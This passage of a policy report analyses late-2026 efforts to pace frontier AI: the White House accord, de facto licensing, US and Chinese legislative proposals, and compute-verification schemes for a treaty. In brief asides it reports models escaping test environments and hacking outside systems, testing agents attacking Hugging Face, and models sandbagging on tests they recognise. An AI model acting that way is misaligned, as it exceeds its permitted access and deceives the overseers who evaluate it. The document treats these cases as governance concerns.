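Of these options, a law gives the most legal certainty and also binds companies that would have refused to sign an agreement. Companies that want a limit on the pace of development therefore have good reason to ask for a law, but asking is also convenient for a company that wants to appear willing to slow down while it waits for Congress.

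### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build AI models, did not sign.

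webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are meant to prevent models from hacking or otherwise getting into systems in unintended ways.
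2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The wording about hacking followed incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in which models reached beyond their test environments, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

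The board committee could be the most useful of the four layers because it gives an internal team someone else to tell if managers ignore it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

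But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations over time. None of the four layers requires a company to publish an auditor's findings or to stop work on a model that fails. They also don't limit how fast anyone develops AI, although leaders of four of the six companies had endorsed a slower pace less than three weeks earlier. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

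The government has since added some supervision by setting up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*. In October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The FTC enforces antitrust law, so its chairman's involvement may reassure companies that meet to discuss standards, but after the Socony-Vacuum ruling they would be unwise to treat his involvement as immunity from that law.

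In early December the six companies also agreed to deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

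These dates let outsiders check by February whether Meta or xAI has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to learn whether the auditor saw enough to judge the company's controls. A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor might break existing law, because the FTC can act against firms that deceive consumers.

Opinions of the accord depend largely on whether people trust companies to regulate themselves. Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), but notes that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Karpf, writing before the signing, doubted that the industry should police itself, because technology companies pursue profit and it takes regulation to change what is profitable. The accord adds useful checks inside each company but does not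 change the commercial reward for being first.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The US government has shown that it can stop a model's release without a new law. An executive order on 1 June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

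Stan (2026) reports in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that talks on voluntary standards for releasing advanced models were under way by early July. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

This arrangement is faster than legislation and clearly has force, since Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. But it is a poor way to set a common pace because, unlike an ordinary licence, it has no published criteria, deadline for a decision or route of appeal. Without published criteria, companies cannot tell how much safety work will satisfy officials or whether they will all be treated alike. Controls on release also leave internal use largely unrestricted, and the attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was still testing.

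### Proposals for legislation

Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and the government could also block risky training. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

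Amodei's ideas have changed over the year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, he compared frontier models to airliners. He wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government would be able to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The testers would work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

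Aviation also shows why authorisation matters. American regulators had let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, investigators found that a dangerous flaw in the plane's flight controls had been missed or played down under this system.

The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was weaker on this point. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, and The Next Web covered it that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough".

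In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added that a company that followed the law should still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees on both points. Anthropic's rewritten bill will be better evidence of the company's position than any of these essays, because courts would apply the bill's wording.

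The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban spares officials from measuring a model's risk, which Lifland and METR both consider difficult at present, but officials must decide which systems the ban covers. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill's definitions would cover models people already use.

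| Approach | Main restriction | Who could stop a model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | Tests, evaluators, a waiting period and pacing | The government, if the risk is too high | An outline for a law |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Outside evaluation | The government, after proving imminent catastrophic risk in court | Anthropic has promised changes |
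| Sanders–Casar ban | No superintelligence or listed precursors | Nobody would need to decide on a permitted pace, because development would be illegal | Introduced, not passed |
| De facto licensing | Government access and delayed release | Officials, through export controls or requests | In use |

In November, Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Amodei's speed limit has a similar target but would slow the process rather than forbid it. Narayanan, who doubts much of the case for slowing down, also prefers regulating recursive self-improvement to regulating superintelligence. Both Casar's ban and Amodei's speed limit would have to define how much AI help is too much. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, so a ban on any AI contribution would stop nearly all their work. If a ban applied only when no human was involved,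 a company could comply by having an employee click "approve".

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a less drastic bill, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. OpenAI published its own blueprint in the same week of June. It proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

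### Regulatory capture, small developers and open models

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks the companies' requests for regulation serve their own interests. On 12 September, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means an industry gets the government to write or apply rules in its favour. He welcomed the voluntary accord but used the same phrase to describe Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

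Anthropic has since partly met his challenge by delaying a training run and trying out a short waiting period. This is some evidence of sincerity, but a sincere company can still propose rules that happen to suit it, so it is more useful to ask which companies each rule would burden most. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. A waiting period would burden the leader most, because the leader would have to leave its best model out of its research while its rivals catch up. Sacks's charge is therefore more plausible for expensive paperwork than for a waiting period.

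Amodei's threshold of computing power would exempt most small developers. But chips get cheaper and methods improve, so small companies will eventually cross a fixed threshold with ordinary products. If the regulator raises the threshold to spare them, it may also exempt models as capable as those it originally meant to test. The regulator would do better to rely on tests of what a model can do, and use computing power only to decide which models to test.

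Open-weight models are harder to accommodate because a rule that required developers to monitor users or recall a model would amount to a ban on them. Strict American rules could also send users to Chinese open models. But because open models cannot be recalled, the case for testing them before release is stronger. A law could accept different safeguards for open models as long as it held them to the same limit on remaining risk as closed ones.

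### Who should be able to block a model

A government with the power to block models could use it against companies it dislikes, and Anthropic has reason to worry about this. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

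In June, Amodei proposed limiting the blocking power to his four dangers and adding protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government used export controls against Anthropic's models without any new law, so a statute that required published reasons, evidence and a quick appeal could restrain officials more than the present arrangement does. It could do so even if officials can stretch any definition, including "loss of control", as opponents of regulation could argue.

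Safety advocates, by contrast, called Anthropic's leaked bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reports. If the government must prove in court that a catastrophe is imminent, it may fail to stop a model whose danger is serious but uncertain. METR's reviews suggest that the evidence will often be uncertain, and the company would hold some of it.

Answering one of these objections worsens the other, because each safeguard against misuse makes it harder to act in time. One compromise is to let an agency suspend a model immediately for a short period but require it to persuade a court before extending the suspension. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX by emergency order three days after the second crash, without first proving in court that another was imminent. If the initial suspension were limited to 14 days, a malicious official could do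 some commercial damage but could not keep a rival's product off the market for long. The law would also have to prevent repeated suspensions on the same evidence.

### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November elections. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it reports that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, that groups favouring AI safety did well, and that strong legislation has become much more likely.

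A bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Most bills also need 60 of 100 Senate votes to end debate. Trump has pushed back on calls for new safety rules, and Sacks opposes Amodei's plan. A law based on the accord's four layers probably has the best chance, because six companies have already accepted these steps and Trump signed a text that includes making them law as a later step. A waiting period would be harder to pass, even with Amodei's support. The full Sanders–Casar ban looks very unlikely to pass while Trump is president.

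Congress can do some things without his agreement. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Committees could demand the details of the government's testing framework, ask auditors how much access they had, and question executives under oath about warnings they ignored. This could show whether the companies are keeping the promises they made in September, though it would not directly slow anyone down.

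If Congress passes nothing, the states will remain the main source of binding rules on frontier safety. Amodei notes that California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws. However, requiring companies to disclose information does not make them wait for one another.

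## Coordination between states

An American law would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba, and a Chinese law would not bind OpenAI. For developers in both countries to slow down together, their governments need an agreement and a way for each to check that the other is keeping it.

### What an agreement has to specify

Negotiators first have to choose whether to limit what finished models can do, how much computing power goes into training them, or how far companies use AI to build better AI. Capability is the most direct guide to danger, but rival governments would argue over test results, and a model that recognises a test can underperform on it. Computing power is a cruder guide, but inspectors can measure it, so the most detailed proposals limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

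Negotiators also have to choose the inspectors. Each country could send its own officials to the other, or both could accept an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors would need the right to visit a suspicious site at short notice, since a data centre can switch to permitted work in minutes.

Finally, the two sides have to agree on penalties. A country that cheats could lose access to foreign chips, or its rival could drop its own limits. The second threat is credible because no government needs permission to restart its programme, but carrying it out would end the agreement.

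Inspectors need to catch any militarily significant violation in time to respond, not every violation. The American arms negotiator Paul Nitze set this standard in the 1980s. For AI, meeting it depends on how many chips a country could hide and what it could do with them before anyone noticed.

One proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so one chip would take about 29,000 days to reach the limit. Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

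| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 9 to 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours |

A secret site with 1,000 chips could exceed this limit in a month. The same site would need about 80 years for a run 1,000 times larger, which is nearer to the scale of today's frontier models, and even 100,000 hidden chips would need most of a year. Newer chips, which are several times as fast, would shorten all these times. A low limit still gives inspectors a useful margin, because a country would exceed the limit long before it could secretly overtake anyone.

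### Counting chips

Very few factories can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of these chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors could record every chip as it leaves the factory, follow it to a data centre and later check that it is still there.

Inspectors could check a random sample of registered chips instead of all of them. Suppose a country registers 1 million chips and secretly moves 1% of them elsewhere. Inspectors who look for 300 of the registered chips, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The same statistics apply to safety tests, where ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 clean trials.

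This method cannot find chips that nobody registered. A country could have bought them before the register began, smuggled them in or made them in a factory that inspectors have never entered. A stock of 10,000 unregistered chips would be only 1% of the registered million, but a country could use it to exceed the 10²⁴ limit in three days. Inspectors could reduce this risk by comparing the register with suppliers' records, such as sales of the specialised memory that AI chips need. They would still have to trust a country's account of its own chipmaking unless they could visit its factories.

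### Monitoring data centres and electricity

Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 H100s uses more electricity than 100,000 American homes, and it needs substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Infrared images show the heat it gives off, and utilities keep records of the power it buys.

A site with 1,000 chips is much harder to spot, because it uses 1.4 megawatts, as plenty of ordinary factories do. A government could also spread one training run over many small sites. That slows training, since the chips have to exchange results over long distances, but researchers have been finding ways to train with much less communication. Each generation of chips also does more work per watt, so a given amount of training becomes harder to detect from its power use.

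Neither photographs nor electricity bills reveal what the chips are computing. They are most useful for telling inspectors which buildings to visit.

### Inspecting training runs

Once inside, inspectors have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would later hand over a record of how it trained the model, including the data and settings. Inspectors would repeat the calculations for a few randomly chosen parts of the record and check the results against the fingerprints. If the developer had left out part of a run, it would be unable to account for some of the fingerprints.

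The fingerprints reveal nothing about the model, and inspectors could repeat the calculations on a computer that never leaves the building. These safeguards are necessary because no company would let a rival state copy its weights. Both governments would still have to trust the chips that store the fingerprints and the computer that checks them, and rival states have never tried such a system on frontier training.

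Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a small group can answer customers' questions on its own. Slow connections would therefore make large training runs impractical while letting a company keep serving customers, although better methods for training across distant groups of chips make this limit less effective too.

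The biggest gap in a treaty that limited only training runs would be research by AI agents. An agent that designs a better training method uses chips in much the same way as an agent that writes software for a bank. To limit recursive self-improvement as well, the treaty would have to let inspectors see what the agents were doing, including some of a company's most valuable secrets.

### Insiders

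People who work on a secret project know things that satellites cannot detect. A treaty could require each country to protect anyone who reports a violation, and could promise asylum to those who flee. Suppose each person on a secret project has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. A project with 500 staff would have a 92% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 50 staff would have a 22% chance.

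The 0.5% figure is invented and would probably be far too high in a police state, where informants risk prison and their families may suffer too. Automation would also reduce the number of potential informants, because a secret project needs fewer people if AI agents do most of the research.

### Better methods

Every limit on computing power weakens as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A developer could then build it without exceeding a limit that would block it today. If AI doubled the speed of this progress, the same reduction would take about two years.

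Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but it would then cover more universities and small companies. They could also ban research into better methods, but such a ban would be very hard to enforce because people can develop ideas on a whiteboard and carry them in their heads. Limits on chips help a little, since researchers need computing power to test ideas, but these limits only slow the improvement in methods. A treaty based on computing power can therefore gain years, but it will eventually need changes.

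### Lessons from two arms control treaties

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 by 1991. Under the treaty, each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. American inspectors X-rayed some of the containers leaving the factory, which let them tell the two missiles apart without seeing the whole design. Inspectors of AI training would similarly have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work while learning as little else as possible.

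The missiles were easier to monitor in other ways. There were fewer than 3,000 of them, and because the treaty banned them completely, a single missile was proof of cheating. Under an AI agreement, millions of chips would remain legal. The missile treaty eventually failed. Inspections stopped in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. American intelligence had detected the tests, but this did not bring Russia back into compliance.

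The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret weapons programme, which employed at least 30,000 people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat.

Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The programme had 30,000 staff over 14 years, so this was one such defection in about 420,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would have about a 0.1% chance of exposure in a year, rather than 92%. Whistleblowers are a poor substitute for inspections, though still a valuable addition to them.

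Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose the secrets of its drug companies and its own defensive research. AI companies would also object that inspections could expose their secrets.

The chips and data centres used for AI resemble missiles in that they are physical, expensive and come from a few factories. The INF Treaty suggests that inspectors could enforce limits on large training runs if both governments wanted them to. Training methods are more like biology, where a small laboratory can do harmful or useful work with the same equipment. The experience with biological weapons suggests that a ban on research would be easy to evade.

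### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The American and Chinese governments are still far from discussing inspections. Their officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*.

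Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks, and argues that they can cooperate in practical ways while competing. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

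Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh. The AI item commits both countries to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a further exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

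The American text is almost the same, but it calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and schedules the next exchange to take place "by November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "SI" instead of "AI", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". Neither text limits what AI systems anyone may build.

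Trump had made clear before the summit that he did not want new limits. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", which he said was China's position too. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The countries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that some experts considered these steps important even though the summit produced no major breakthrough.

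About a week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, continued to promote the dialogue. On 10 November he said the two sides would share methods for testing models and set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The administration seems willing to exchange information with China but not to accept shared rules.

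It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi again urged coordination on AI safety, but does not mention a dialogue session. No report of a separate session seems to have appeared by the end of the month, though officials could have met without announcing it. The new trade board, by contrast, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

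Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting also differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, which the Chinese account does not mention. On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Until either government publishes the guardrails, there is little reason to think they restrict anything.

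The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. US officials could quickly call to explain what had happened. But the governments have not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what would follow an alert. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria either side could still misread a technical failure.

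A government also cannot warn another about an incident it does not know about. OpenAI took 83 days to write to Australia about the Medicare breach, and a hotline between presidents would not have shortened that delay. Such a hotline therefore depends on companies noticing incidents and on laws that make them tell their own governments promptly.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and will use the role to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the prime minister's office, lists four subjects for the compact: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial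 use.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it more useful than a group of allies. But it works by consensus, so Trump could block anything that resembles the global rules he rejected in Shenzhen. The most likely result is a set of general principles. Twenty-eight countries signed general principles at Bletchley in 2023, and companies kept speeding up AI development.

The part on disclosure could achieve more. If G20 members agreed on what counts as a serious AI incident and how soon to report it, the United States and China could use the same definitions for their channel. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. The drawback is that Britain would lose the chance to try out reporting rules at home first and offer other countries something that already works.

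### Proposals to slow or stop

Other proposals would restrict development itself. The shortest, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll by the institute in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

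The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a good argument against an American ban that China ignores, but not against a ban that both countries keep. The statement calling for the ban sets a goal for a treaty but leaves open who would take part, how to measure consensus and who would check compliance.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted those terms a month later in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility. The threshold is so low because 16 H100s could reach the training limit in about five years, as the table above shows.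 The coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

This is much stricter than a slowdown. The limit would be about a twentieth of the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. People could keep using safe existing models, but companies could not train new ones at anything like today's scale. In 2025, the draft's supporters thought it would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once, but they warned that better methods could undermine it and that the political will did not exist. Methods have improved greatly since then, and governments are still not close to agreeing.

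Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development on its own as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, which could follow the institute's draft or the project's own Plan A. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, the United States would move to Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing the race while trying to slow China down.

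A pause of this kind is a credible signal because a government that only wanted to look cooperative would not give up part of its lead. The fallback also gives China a reason to negotiate, since if it refused a deal, the United States would resume competing and try harder to hold it back.

Much of the negotiation and technical preparation for an agreement would have to come before a pause, because the United States could not pause alone for as long as they might take. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier in early December. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, they would match today's best American models after about three months of a complete American pause. The United States could wait somewhat longer than that, because it would still have far more chips than China and Chinese companies would have no newer American models to learn from. But it could not wait six years, which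 is how long the talks that led to the INF Treaty took after they began in 1981.

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a general pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can make it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed this could be done safely. He wants democracies to coordinate among themselves first and keep their export controls on China.

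| | Main limit | Who acts first | If China refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Not specified | Not specified |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | No large training runs or dangerous research | The United States and China together | There is no agreement of the intended kind |
| AI Futures Project | A pause, then a negotiated slowdown | The United States | Slow development and efforts to slow China |
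| Amodei | Tests and waiting periods, with no general pause | The United States and other democracies | Continued chip controls and an American lead |

Amodei's first reason is strongest against a pause by democracies alone. If inspectors could reliably confirm that China had stopped too, no authoritarian state would build AI first. His argument against a joint pause therefore depends on doubts about verification. Those doubts are justified for hidden research but weaker for very large training runs.

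Starting with democracies has practical advantages. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, so they could set up a register without waiting for China. They could also test inspections on one another and find the faults before a rival could exploit them. But an agreement among democracies cannot slow Chinese developers, and Beijing may see the group as an alliance against China. The group's value for a later treaty depends on whether China could join on equal terms.

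### Chip controls as leverage

American controls on chips could help bring about such a treaty, because a country short of chips has a reason to bargain for them. The United States could offer to sell China advanced chips that inspectors had registered, in return for the right to check how Chinese companies use them. Each sale would make the agreement easier to verify.

Washington has not made that offer. It has used the controls to keep China behind, and they give it little leverage if China cannot get them lifted by cooperating. The latest rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who said the new curbs would test the fragile improvement in relations, and Brookings lists the controls among the issues that the AI dialogue has to address. The controls have not destroyed all trust, since the leaders still met and agreed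 to draw up a plan for stable relations. But so far they have agreed only on measures that require little of either side, so these agreements are a poor test of how much trust there is.

The controls may also make verification harder. Counting chips works best if every country's chips come from the same few factories. If China cannot buy foreign chips, it has more reason to build its own, in factories that foreign inspectors have never seen. China has long wanted its own chip industry and would build one anyway, but its pace depends partly on whether it can buy chipmaking machines. A government that hoped for a treaty might therefore keep strict controls on the machines and be more willing to sell registered chips.

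China could accept the chips and later expel the inspectors. Engineers have suggested chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence, so the seller could respond by refusing to renew it. China is unlikely to accept a foreign off switch in its data centres. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in a much weaker chip, the H20. China might consider such a system if both countries shared control of the licences and American data centres had to use the same chips, but the United States would then have to give China some power over the American AI industry.
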